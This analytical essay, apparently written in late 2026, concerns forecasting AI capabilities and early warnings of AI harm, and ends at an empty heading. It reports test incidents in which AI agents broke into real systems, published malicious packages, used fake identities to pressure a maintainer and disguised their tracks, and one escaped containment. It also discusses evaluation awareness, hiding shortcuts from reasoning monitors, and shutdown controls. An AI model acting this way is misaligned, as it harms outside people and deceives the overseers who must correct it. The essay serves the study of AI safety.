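About seven months passed between the first success on The Last Ones and the November test of GPT-6.2 Astra. In that time, the length of task a model can do would grow by a factor of 1.8 on the institute's older trend and 2.8 on its February trend. If The Last Ones takes an expert 20 hours, a model that followed these trends would have reached tasks of 36 to 56 hours by November. To use that as a forecast, someone would have needed to know how long Zero Energy would take an expert. Thesis9 notes that the institute can't say precisely how much harder the new range is.

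The trend was a useful warning that harder tests were needed. In its April report, AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models, but it didn't give a date for the harder ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said after the December result that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027 (Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). If he meant early 2027, the forecast was off by only a few months, which would be quite good for a forecast of a financial crisis but could matter a lot to a company planning its defences.

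Forecasting AI capabilities is somewhere between tracking a hurricane and watching a credit boom. Testers could see that ability was growing and roughly how fast, but they didn't know where the next important threshold was.

### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

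Longer-range forecasts about mathematics look even worse. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the typical AI researcher thought it would take around four decades for AI to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Live Science reported that thousands of AI agents had found it in 88 hours. This is far ahead of what the survey implied, although one result doesn't show that AI can prove such theorems routinely.

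Even people who work closely with the trends can underestimate growth. One research group studied how long a task models can do without writing out any reasoning, which matters because people often monitor models by reading that reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the group predicted that this time horizon would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. Even the low end of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.

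Other forecasts overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI automating AI research within about two years. When the group checked its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but the software industry as a whole did not reach that share in that time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021.

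These examples aren't a random sample, but they suggest that outsiders have tended to underestimate AI test scores, while people close to the technology have tended to expect practical effects too soon. That would make sense, since a model can pass a test long before companies reorganise their work around it. A fair comparison would need forecasts registered in advance and scored against a simple baseline, such as extending the latest trend.

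That baseline has errors too. METR's original trend, published in March 2025, had horizons doubling every seven months, and the best model at the time had a horizon of just under an hour. Extending the trend by a year gives about three hours, but the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was five hours.

Some warnings are too vague to score. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was "months, not years" from getting past prevailing cybersecurity, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. The alliance didn't define what would count as getting past it. The December results are consistent with the warning, but they involved no defenders.

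### Fire alarms and canaries

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a clear signal before AI matches human abilities in general. The essay draws on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. Smoke under a door can be better evidence of a fire, but people may still worry that reacting to it will make them look foolish.

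The essay also claims that even the people building a technology often can't tell that it is close. Its example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later.

Yudkowsky seems to have been mostly right that progress can surprise experts. The people who built Zero Energy knew more about such tests than almost anyone, and they didn't expect a model to pass on the first try. The social part of his argument looks weaker now. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the year by which AI researchers gave machines even odds of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Geo News reports that by late 2026 the British prime minister was publicly describing a "tipping point".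 Gradual evidence can evidently worry people without a single alarm, but they still disagree about how close the danger is, which an alarm was supposed to settle.

In their 2021 paper *Artificial Canaries*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more practical approach. Experts would be asked which milestones stand between current AI and some important outcome, and the answers would be used to map how those milestones depend on one another. A milestone that would make many others possible is a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of poisonous air. Their candidate canaries for human-level AI included flexible memory and the ability to form symbol-like representations.

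The method is sensible because researchers choose the signs before anyone knows the outcome, but these particular canaries have been hard to use. Researchers still disagree about whether language models form symbol-like representations, so two teams could look at the same model and reach different conclusions. Models also gained many abilities through more training and computing power while researchers were still arguing about whether they had reached these milestones and how to describe what went on inside them.

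The Last Ones worked better as an early warning, although nobody designed it as one. Anyone running the test could see whether a model had finished, and one finished about seven months before a model beat the harder network. This is only one case, and the institute built the harder network itself, so the gap can't show how long people would have between a test result and real harm.

### What outsiders cannot see

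People outside AI companies mostly study released models, but the most capable ones may not be public. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI released the model that month, and the public saw the institute's results on December 1. The delay was fairly short, but that depended on OpenAI giving the institute access. OpenAI had also disclosed before GPT-6 Astra's release that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk for the model. A company that disclosed nothing could leave outsiders months behind. If horizons double every four months, a model kept secret for eight months could handle tasks four times as long as public models can.

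A model can also change a lot under the same name. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that the earlier version had failed. Someone tracking only the names and release dates of new models would have missed this improvement.

Results from the leading companies' closed models give some advance notice of what models that anyone can download will be able to do. AISI estimates that these open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, defenders who see a closed model beat Zero Energy in December could expect an open-weight model to do the same between roughly April and July. This is probably the closest AI forecasting comes to tracking a storm that has already formed.

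Growth in ability is also hard to measure once tests become too easy. A perfect score shows that a model meets the test's requirements, but not how far it exceeds them. Zero Energy can no longer separate the Astra models by success rate, though it still shows that the newer one is nearly three times as fast. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that researchers are running out of tests that can set an upper limit on ability. Scores can also mislead if a model has seen the answers during training.

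More spending can raise that floor. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker with more money than the testers might therefore achieve more with the same model.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Projecting any of these trends forward assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect slower growth. Much of the recent speed came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could expand this quickly because it began as a small part of their spending. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only twice before reaching 100%. The post therefore forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In cybersecurity, at least, there was no sign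 of a slowdown by December.

AI's growing role in research could have the opposite effect. Geo News reports that Narayan told Sky News defence is getting harder because "AI is improving AI". The size of the effect depends on how much of the progress comes from research. Suppose half comes from better ideas and half from more computing power. If AI doubles the speed of research but not the supply of chips, total progress becomes 1.5 times as fast, and a doubling time of 4 months falls to 2.7 months. That would be a clear change, but testers could detect it and adjust.

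A feedback loop, in which each better model speeds up work on the next, would be harder to see early. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After one year, the horizon would be only about 30% longer than with steady four-month doublings. METR couldn't detect that difference in its measurement of any one model, because the top of its interval for a single model was 13 times the bottom. The horizon would be about six times as long as with steady doublings after two years and about 7,000 times as long after three, though a shortage of computing power or slow experiments would probably limit growth before then.

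## AI misbehaviour and misuse: whether small incidents come before large ones

A capable AI model could cause a disaster by doing something its developers didn't intend, or somebody could use it as a weapon. In 2026, mild failures of AI models came before more serious ones of the same kind. But mild failures are so common that they were little help in predicting which model would fail seriously, or when. Good behaviour in tests is also becoming weaker evidence of safety, because newer models recognise more of the tests as tests.

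### Counting incidents

Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes strike by counting small ones. A similar law for AI incidents would be very useful. Suppose that 100 incidents a year cause at least $1 million of damage, and that the number falls by a fixed factor each time the damage increases tenfold:

incidents a year causing at least D = 100 × (D ÷ $1 million)^(−k)

If k is 1, an incident causing at least $1 billion of damage happens every 10 years on average. The average gap is about 15 months if k is 0.7 and 79 years if k is 1.3.

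No one appears to have measured k for AI incidents, and the available records are not good enough to measure it well. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on press reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, but that increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it. The entries are also hard to compare. For example, a May 2026 entry about a law firm's alleged use of Anthropic's model Claude lists "judicial integrity" among the things harmed, which is hard to put on the same scale as a stolen database. That entry rests on two reports, and software classified the type of harm.

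Missing reports can distort k as well as the total. Suppose k is really 1, so 10 of the 100 incidents cause at least $10 million of damage, but only half of the other 90 reach the database. The database then has 55 incidents, 10 of them large, and k appears to be 0.74. Extrapolating from the large incidents with that k would make a $1 billion incident seem about three times as frequent as it really is. If companies instead kept their worst incidents secret, $1 billion incidents would seem rarer than they really are.

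A law of this kind also works only if small and large incidents have the same causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. But slips and falls have little to do with explosions, and earlier releases of flammable vapour at the refinery were a much better warning. Counting chatbots' factual errors may be a similarly poor way to predict whether an AI agent will attack a network.

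### An attack during a test

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models on simulated networks where they had to find a hidden piece of data. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5.

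| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

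The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic and ended all the runs within about an hour. The team found the problem through general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

The test was partly to blame, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside tests, and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

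### Incidents that nobody noticed at the time

Anthropic found its own incidents because another company had reported one. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. The review found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Two had not noticed, according to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

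The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Mythos 5 then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

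The first search missed some of the runs with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among those runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that Anthropic judged much less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal real-world impact. For example, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or a password-like token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

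In one of them, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later. US authorities criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

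| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems | January 2026 | September 9 |
| Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip | July 18 | October 9 |
| Mythos 5 attacked the software project | July 25–28 | August 4 |

The attack on the software project became public before the two earlier incidents did. Those incidents could not have served as warnings of it, because nobody outside Anthropic knew about them and Anthropic hadn't yet found the one from January.

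### Which mild failures become serious

Anthropic attributes its incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It had already described milder forms of both in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' login details.

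Yet Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would do anything this severe. The company knew about the weakness, but it had never tried a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real, so it did not know that these conditions would make the weakness dangerous.

Mild failures are also a poor guide to which models will go further. After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how far each model went towards attacking an outsider. All eight often took the first of five steps, investigating an outside target, but they differed enormously in how often they reached the last step, trying to deliver malicious code.

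| Model | Runs that reached the last step |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A model's reason for stopping may be a better sign. When Opus 5 gave up, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 never reached the last step either, but it mostly reasoned about practical obstacles. A model that stops only because it can't continue may go further once it becomes more capable. OpenAI's two more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did go further, although when they stopped, they also mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers only three OpenAI models and the reasons come from the models' own written reasoning.

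Asking a model directly whether an attack would cause harm is less informative than it sounds, because the model may attack even when it says yes. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the software maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The more of this information the summary contained, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

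### Tests that models recognise

Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders much less often than Mythos 5. They may be better behaved, or just better at recognising tests (evaluation awareness). Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The newer models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement this awareness explained.

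A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then:

rate of bad behaviour in tests = rate when the model suspects nothing × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

If the model attacks in 30% of cases when it suspects nothing, and it never recognises a test, testers will measure 30%. If its successor recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will measure 3%. The measured rate will fall tenfold, but the successor will be just as dangerous whenever it suspects nothing.

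Models can also behave worse in a test because they think nothing in it is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. But models sometimes think real work is fake too, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that this kind of reasoning appeared in 0.76% of internal use, which would be 7,600 cases in a million tasks. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

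OpenAI's newest model raises the same problem. In November 2026, the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But the model's system card also reports more signs that it recognised when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The lower rate of improper actions is good news, but it's weaker evidence than the same result from a model that didn't recognise tests.

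Even a test that no model recognises can miss a rare failure. Opus 5.5 didn't reach the last step in any of 300 runs. A model that reached it once in 1,000 runs on average would have a 74% chance of the same result, yet it would attack about 1,000 times in a million similar tasks.

### Signs that training removes

Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone relying on the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement while missing more than a third of the shortcuts.

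Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found much the same thing in a deliberate experiment in 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without showing this in its reasoning. This suggests the effect is fairly general. Google says this is why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, and found that it would have missed the attack in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

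The models kept writing that the targets were simulated, which at first misled Anthropic's own staff, who in July described the break-ins as closer to operational failures. About six weeks later, after experiments that changed the evidence available to the models, the staff concluded that the models had interpreted that evidence selectively. The published interpretation of a warning sign can therefore change a lot within weeks.

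How often a model's reasoning doesn't match its actions may also vary a lot between models. In tests of whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun, AISI found a mismatch in 65% of cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models. AISI doesn't know what explains the difference.

### Whether small failures teach enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that early signs will not prevent the failure that matters most. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they argue that a sign is of little use without a theory to interpret it. Their example is the Titan, a carbon-fibre submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its builder, OceanGate, fitted sensors to detect weakness in the hull. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the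 sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The Titan made several more deep dives without trouble before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

The OceanGate example is a good one, but it also shows that a warning can be useful without a full theory. The company's director of marine operations said in 2018 that the hull might fail within milliseconds, and the company fired him. Nobody could have calculated how many more dives the hull would survive, but the change in strain was reason enough to stop diving. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accept this, since they want development of more powerful AI to stop. The harder problem is persuading a company to stop when its next few dives may well succeed.

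Their other main argument is that survivable failures differ from a fatal one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning shot must come from a much weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the COVID-19 pandemic didn't lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak.

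Others expect failures to grow gradually enough for developers to correct them along the way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a version of this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right the first time an AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but he thinks they can learn how from earlier experiments and failures.

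The best recent evidence for Christiano's view is that Anthropic's models improved after their failures. In the company's recreation of the malicious-package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training, and it has reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Developers have clearly learned something from these failures, though some of the measured improvement may come from models recognising the tests.

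The failures have not grown very gradually, however. Anthropic has used the similarity between a new model and its predecessors as evidence that the new one isn't deceiving its testers. That argument would have been falsely reassuring about Mythos 5, which reached the last step of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the less capable Opus 4.8. The true gap may be smaller, because many of Opus 4.8's runs ended early when it ran out of working memory. Even so, the trend was not smooth, since the rate then fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

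Anthropic also investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find a single root cause. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft whose cabin caught fire in 1967, killing its crew. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers can often reduce a bad behaviour without knowing what caused it, but then they have less reason to expect the remedy to work on a more capable model.

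So far, the evidence supports Christiano's claim that developers learn something useful from failures. We can't yet tell whether they will learn enough in time, because no model has been able to stop people from correcting it. Evaluation awareness is the strongest reason for doubt, since developers need to see failures to correct them gradually, and tests won't reveal the failures of a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

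### When a person chooses to attack

People who use AI to do harm can choose when to attack, as Egypt and Syria did in 1973, so a long quiet period is not very reassuring. Defenders can instead monitor what models are able to do, who has access to them, and how often people try to misuse them. None of these is enough without the others, because:

successful attacks = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

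If people attempt 1,000 attacks a year and each has a 0.01% chance of success, one will succeed every 10 years on average. If better models raise the chance to 1%, 10 will succeed each year on average, but a count of attempts would not show the change.

AI companies can see some attempts to misuse their models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The August report gave some warning that attackers were handing more of their work to AI, but it came only weeks before Anthropic detected the spying campaign in mid-September, and it didn't identify the group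 or its targets.

These reports also leave out attackers whom nobody caught and those who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can see what they do. If companies detect fewer attempts, attackers may therefore have given up or moved to open-weight models. To tell which explanation is more worrying, defenders need to know how capable those models are.

Smaller terrorist attacks can show that a very large one is plausible, but not who will carry it out, how or when. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. From how attacks become rarer as they become deadlier, they estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one as deadly as September 11 during that period. The estimate assumes that this pattern stays the same, and AI could change it by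 making large attacks easier.

Failed attempts can give a more specific warning. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless, and although neighbours complained about the smell, nobody identified the anthrax for years. In June 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people, but the police first suspected a local resident. Nine months later it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. A better investigation of either earlier attack might have prevented the one on the subway.

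Aum gave these warnings partly because its members found such weapons hard to make and use. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, attackers will fail 19 times on average before they first succeed. If AI raises the chance to 50%, they will fail once on average, and half of them will succeed on the first try. Better models could therefore make attacks more dangerous and remove many of the failures that would have exposed the attackers.

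## Whether AI warnings leave time to act, and who acts

A warning is usable only if people can respond before the harm arrives. Israel's plans in 1973 assumed 48 hours' notice of an attack, but it got about ten. With AI, some responses take less than a minute and others take years. A test result can therefore come early enough for a company to stop a training run but too late for a parliament to pass a law.

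### How long each response takes

| Response | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a running model | OpenAI, September 20, 2026 | Almost three hours |
| Repair research systems | OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days |
| Delay training to improve safeguards | Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks |
| Install a security update | Windows users, 2017 | Many had not done it after 59 days |
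| Pass a state law | California's SB 53, 2025 | About a year |
| Pass a law for many countries | EU AI Act, from 2021 | Over four years until developers of general-purpose models had duties |

In the first example, an OpenAI model that should have been offline found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

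OpenAI now has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The 35 seconds exclude noticing a problem and deciding what to do, and with September's timings for those steps, the whole response would have taken about 19 minutes. That is fast compared with the 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into the UK's hardest test network. But a fast stop doesn't help if nobody notices the problem in time, as with the false police tip that Anthropic found months later. The system also works only on computers the company controls, so it can't stop a model that the public has already downloaded.

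Laws are much slower. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to greet another tree. SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year.

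### Setting the alarm below the danger level

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at this level as one that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

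If a company discovers that a model has reached such a level before the safeguards are ready, the warning has come too late. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework therefore includes "early warning evaluations", which have a lower alert threshold. An alert means a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In the first version of the framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat the tests for every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

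How much lower should the alert threshold be? The worst case is a model that scores just below it, because testers then learn nothing until the next round. If D is the dangerous level, d the doubling time of ability, g the gap between tests and r the time needed to respond, then:

alert threshold = D × 2^(−(g + r) ÷ d)

If ability doubles every four months and is tested every three, it grows by 68% between tests. An alert set at 59% of the dangerous level might therefore not go off until ability reaches that level, leaving no time to respond. The table shows how much wider the margin must be for slower responses, using 40-hour tasks as an invented danger level.

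| Time needed to respond | Alert threshold, as a share of the dangerous level | Alert threshold if danger begins at 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 24 hours |
| 1 month | 50% | 20 hours |
| 3 months | 35% | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 21% | 8 hours |
| 12 months | 7% | 3 hours |
| 24 months | 0.9% | 22 minutes |

Testing monthly instead of quarterly would raise the threshold for a three-month response from 35% to 50%, so there would be fewer needless alerts. More frequent testing makes less difference to slow responses. A government that needs two years to pass a law would have to start when models could manage only 22-minute tasks, when few people would see any danger.

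These margins also depend on accurate estimates. If a company allows three months for its response, but ability doubles every three months instead of the estimated four, it could have as little as six weeks. If the doubling time is right but the tests understate the model's ability by half, the model could pass the dangerous level a month before the alert. An error of that size is quite possible, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the UK institute's spending limit.

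Google has already had such an alert. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Google's first cybersecurity level but had not reached the level itself, and that a later version might reach it within a few months. Google sped up its work on safeguards. That November it judged that the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, still hadn't reached the level. The early alert probably did little harm, because preparing safeguards sooner takes fairly few resources. By the cost-loss rule, an alert that is far too doubtful to justify stopping a training run can still justify a small step like this one.

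A margin doesn't help if the harm happens during the test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk. Testing a dangerous AI model can create some of the danger, whereas measuring a volcano doesn't make it more likely to erupt.

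### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was already holding back one model when the attack on Hugging Face came to light. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model designed for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

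OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in late July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be at the Critical level as reasons for new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The public therefore had two weeks' notice that Astra might be at the Critical level before OpenAI confirmed it, and the model already existed when that notice was given.

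Anthropic did not pause at that time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held.

The escape on September 20 came 33 days after OpenAI had announced better security for its test environments. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the earlier improvements were insufficient. In this second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and trying further attacks on its own system. Training restarted on October 1 with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than resume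 training the model that had escaped.

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. In November the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), explained that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

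The attack on Hugging Face may still have influenced Anthropic indirectly. Amodei (2026) cites it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. The other is that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. But the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and six more weeks of security work could be valuable even if that date doesn't change.

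Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Lifland's group estimates that keeping to this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay full automation by about two months. These are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that a short wait repeated for every model would delay automation more than a longer delay to a single training run.

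In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop because slowing down a little is not enough.

Much of this disagreement is about how much time the response needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it would take many years. Since Amodei puts the US lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, Lifland concludes that the US can't get enough time by slowing down alone. He wants an early pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right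 about the time needed, even a very good warning a year ahead would come too late for any one country to act on alone.

### Who decides to stop

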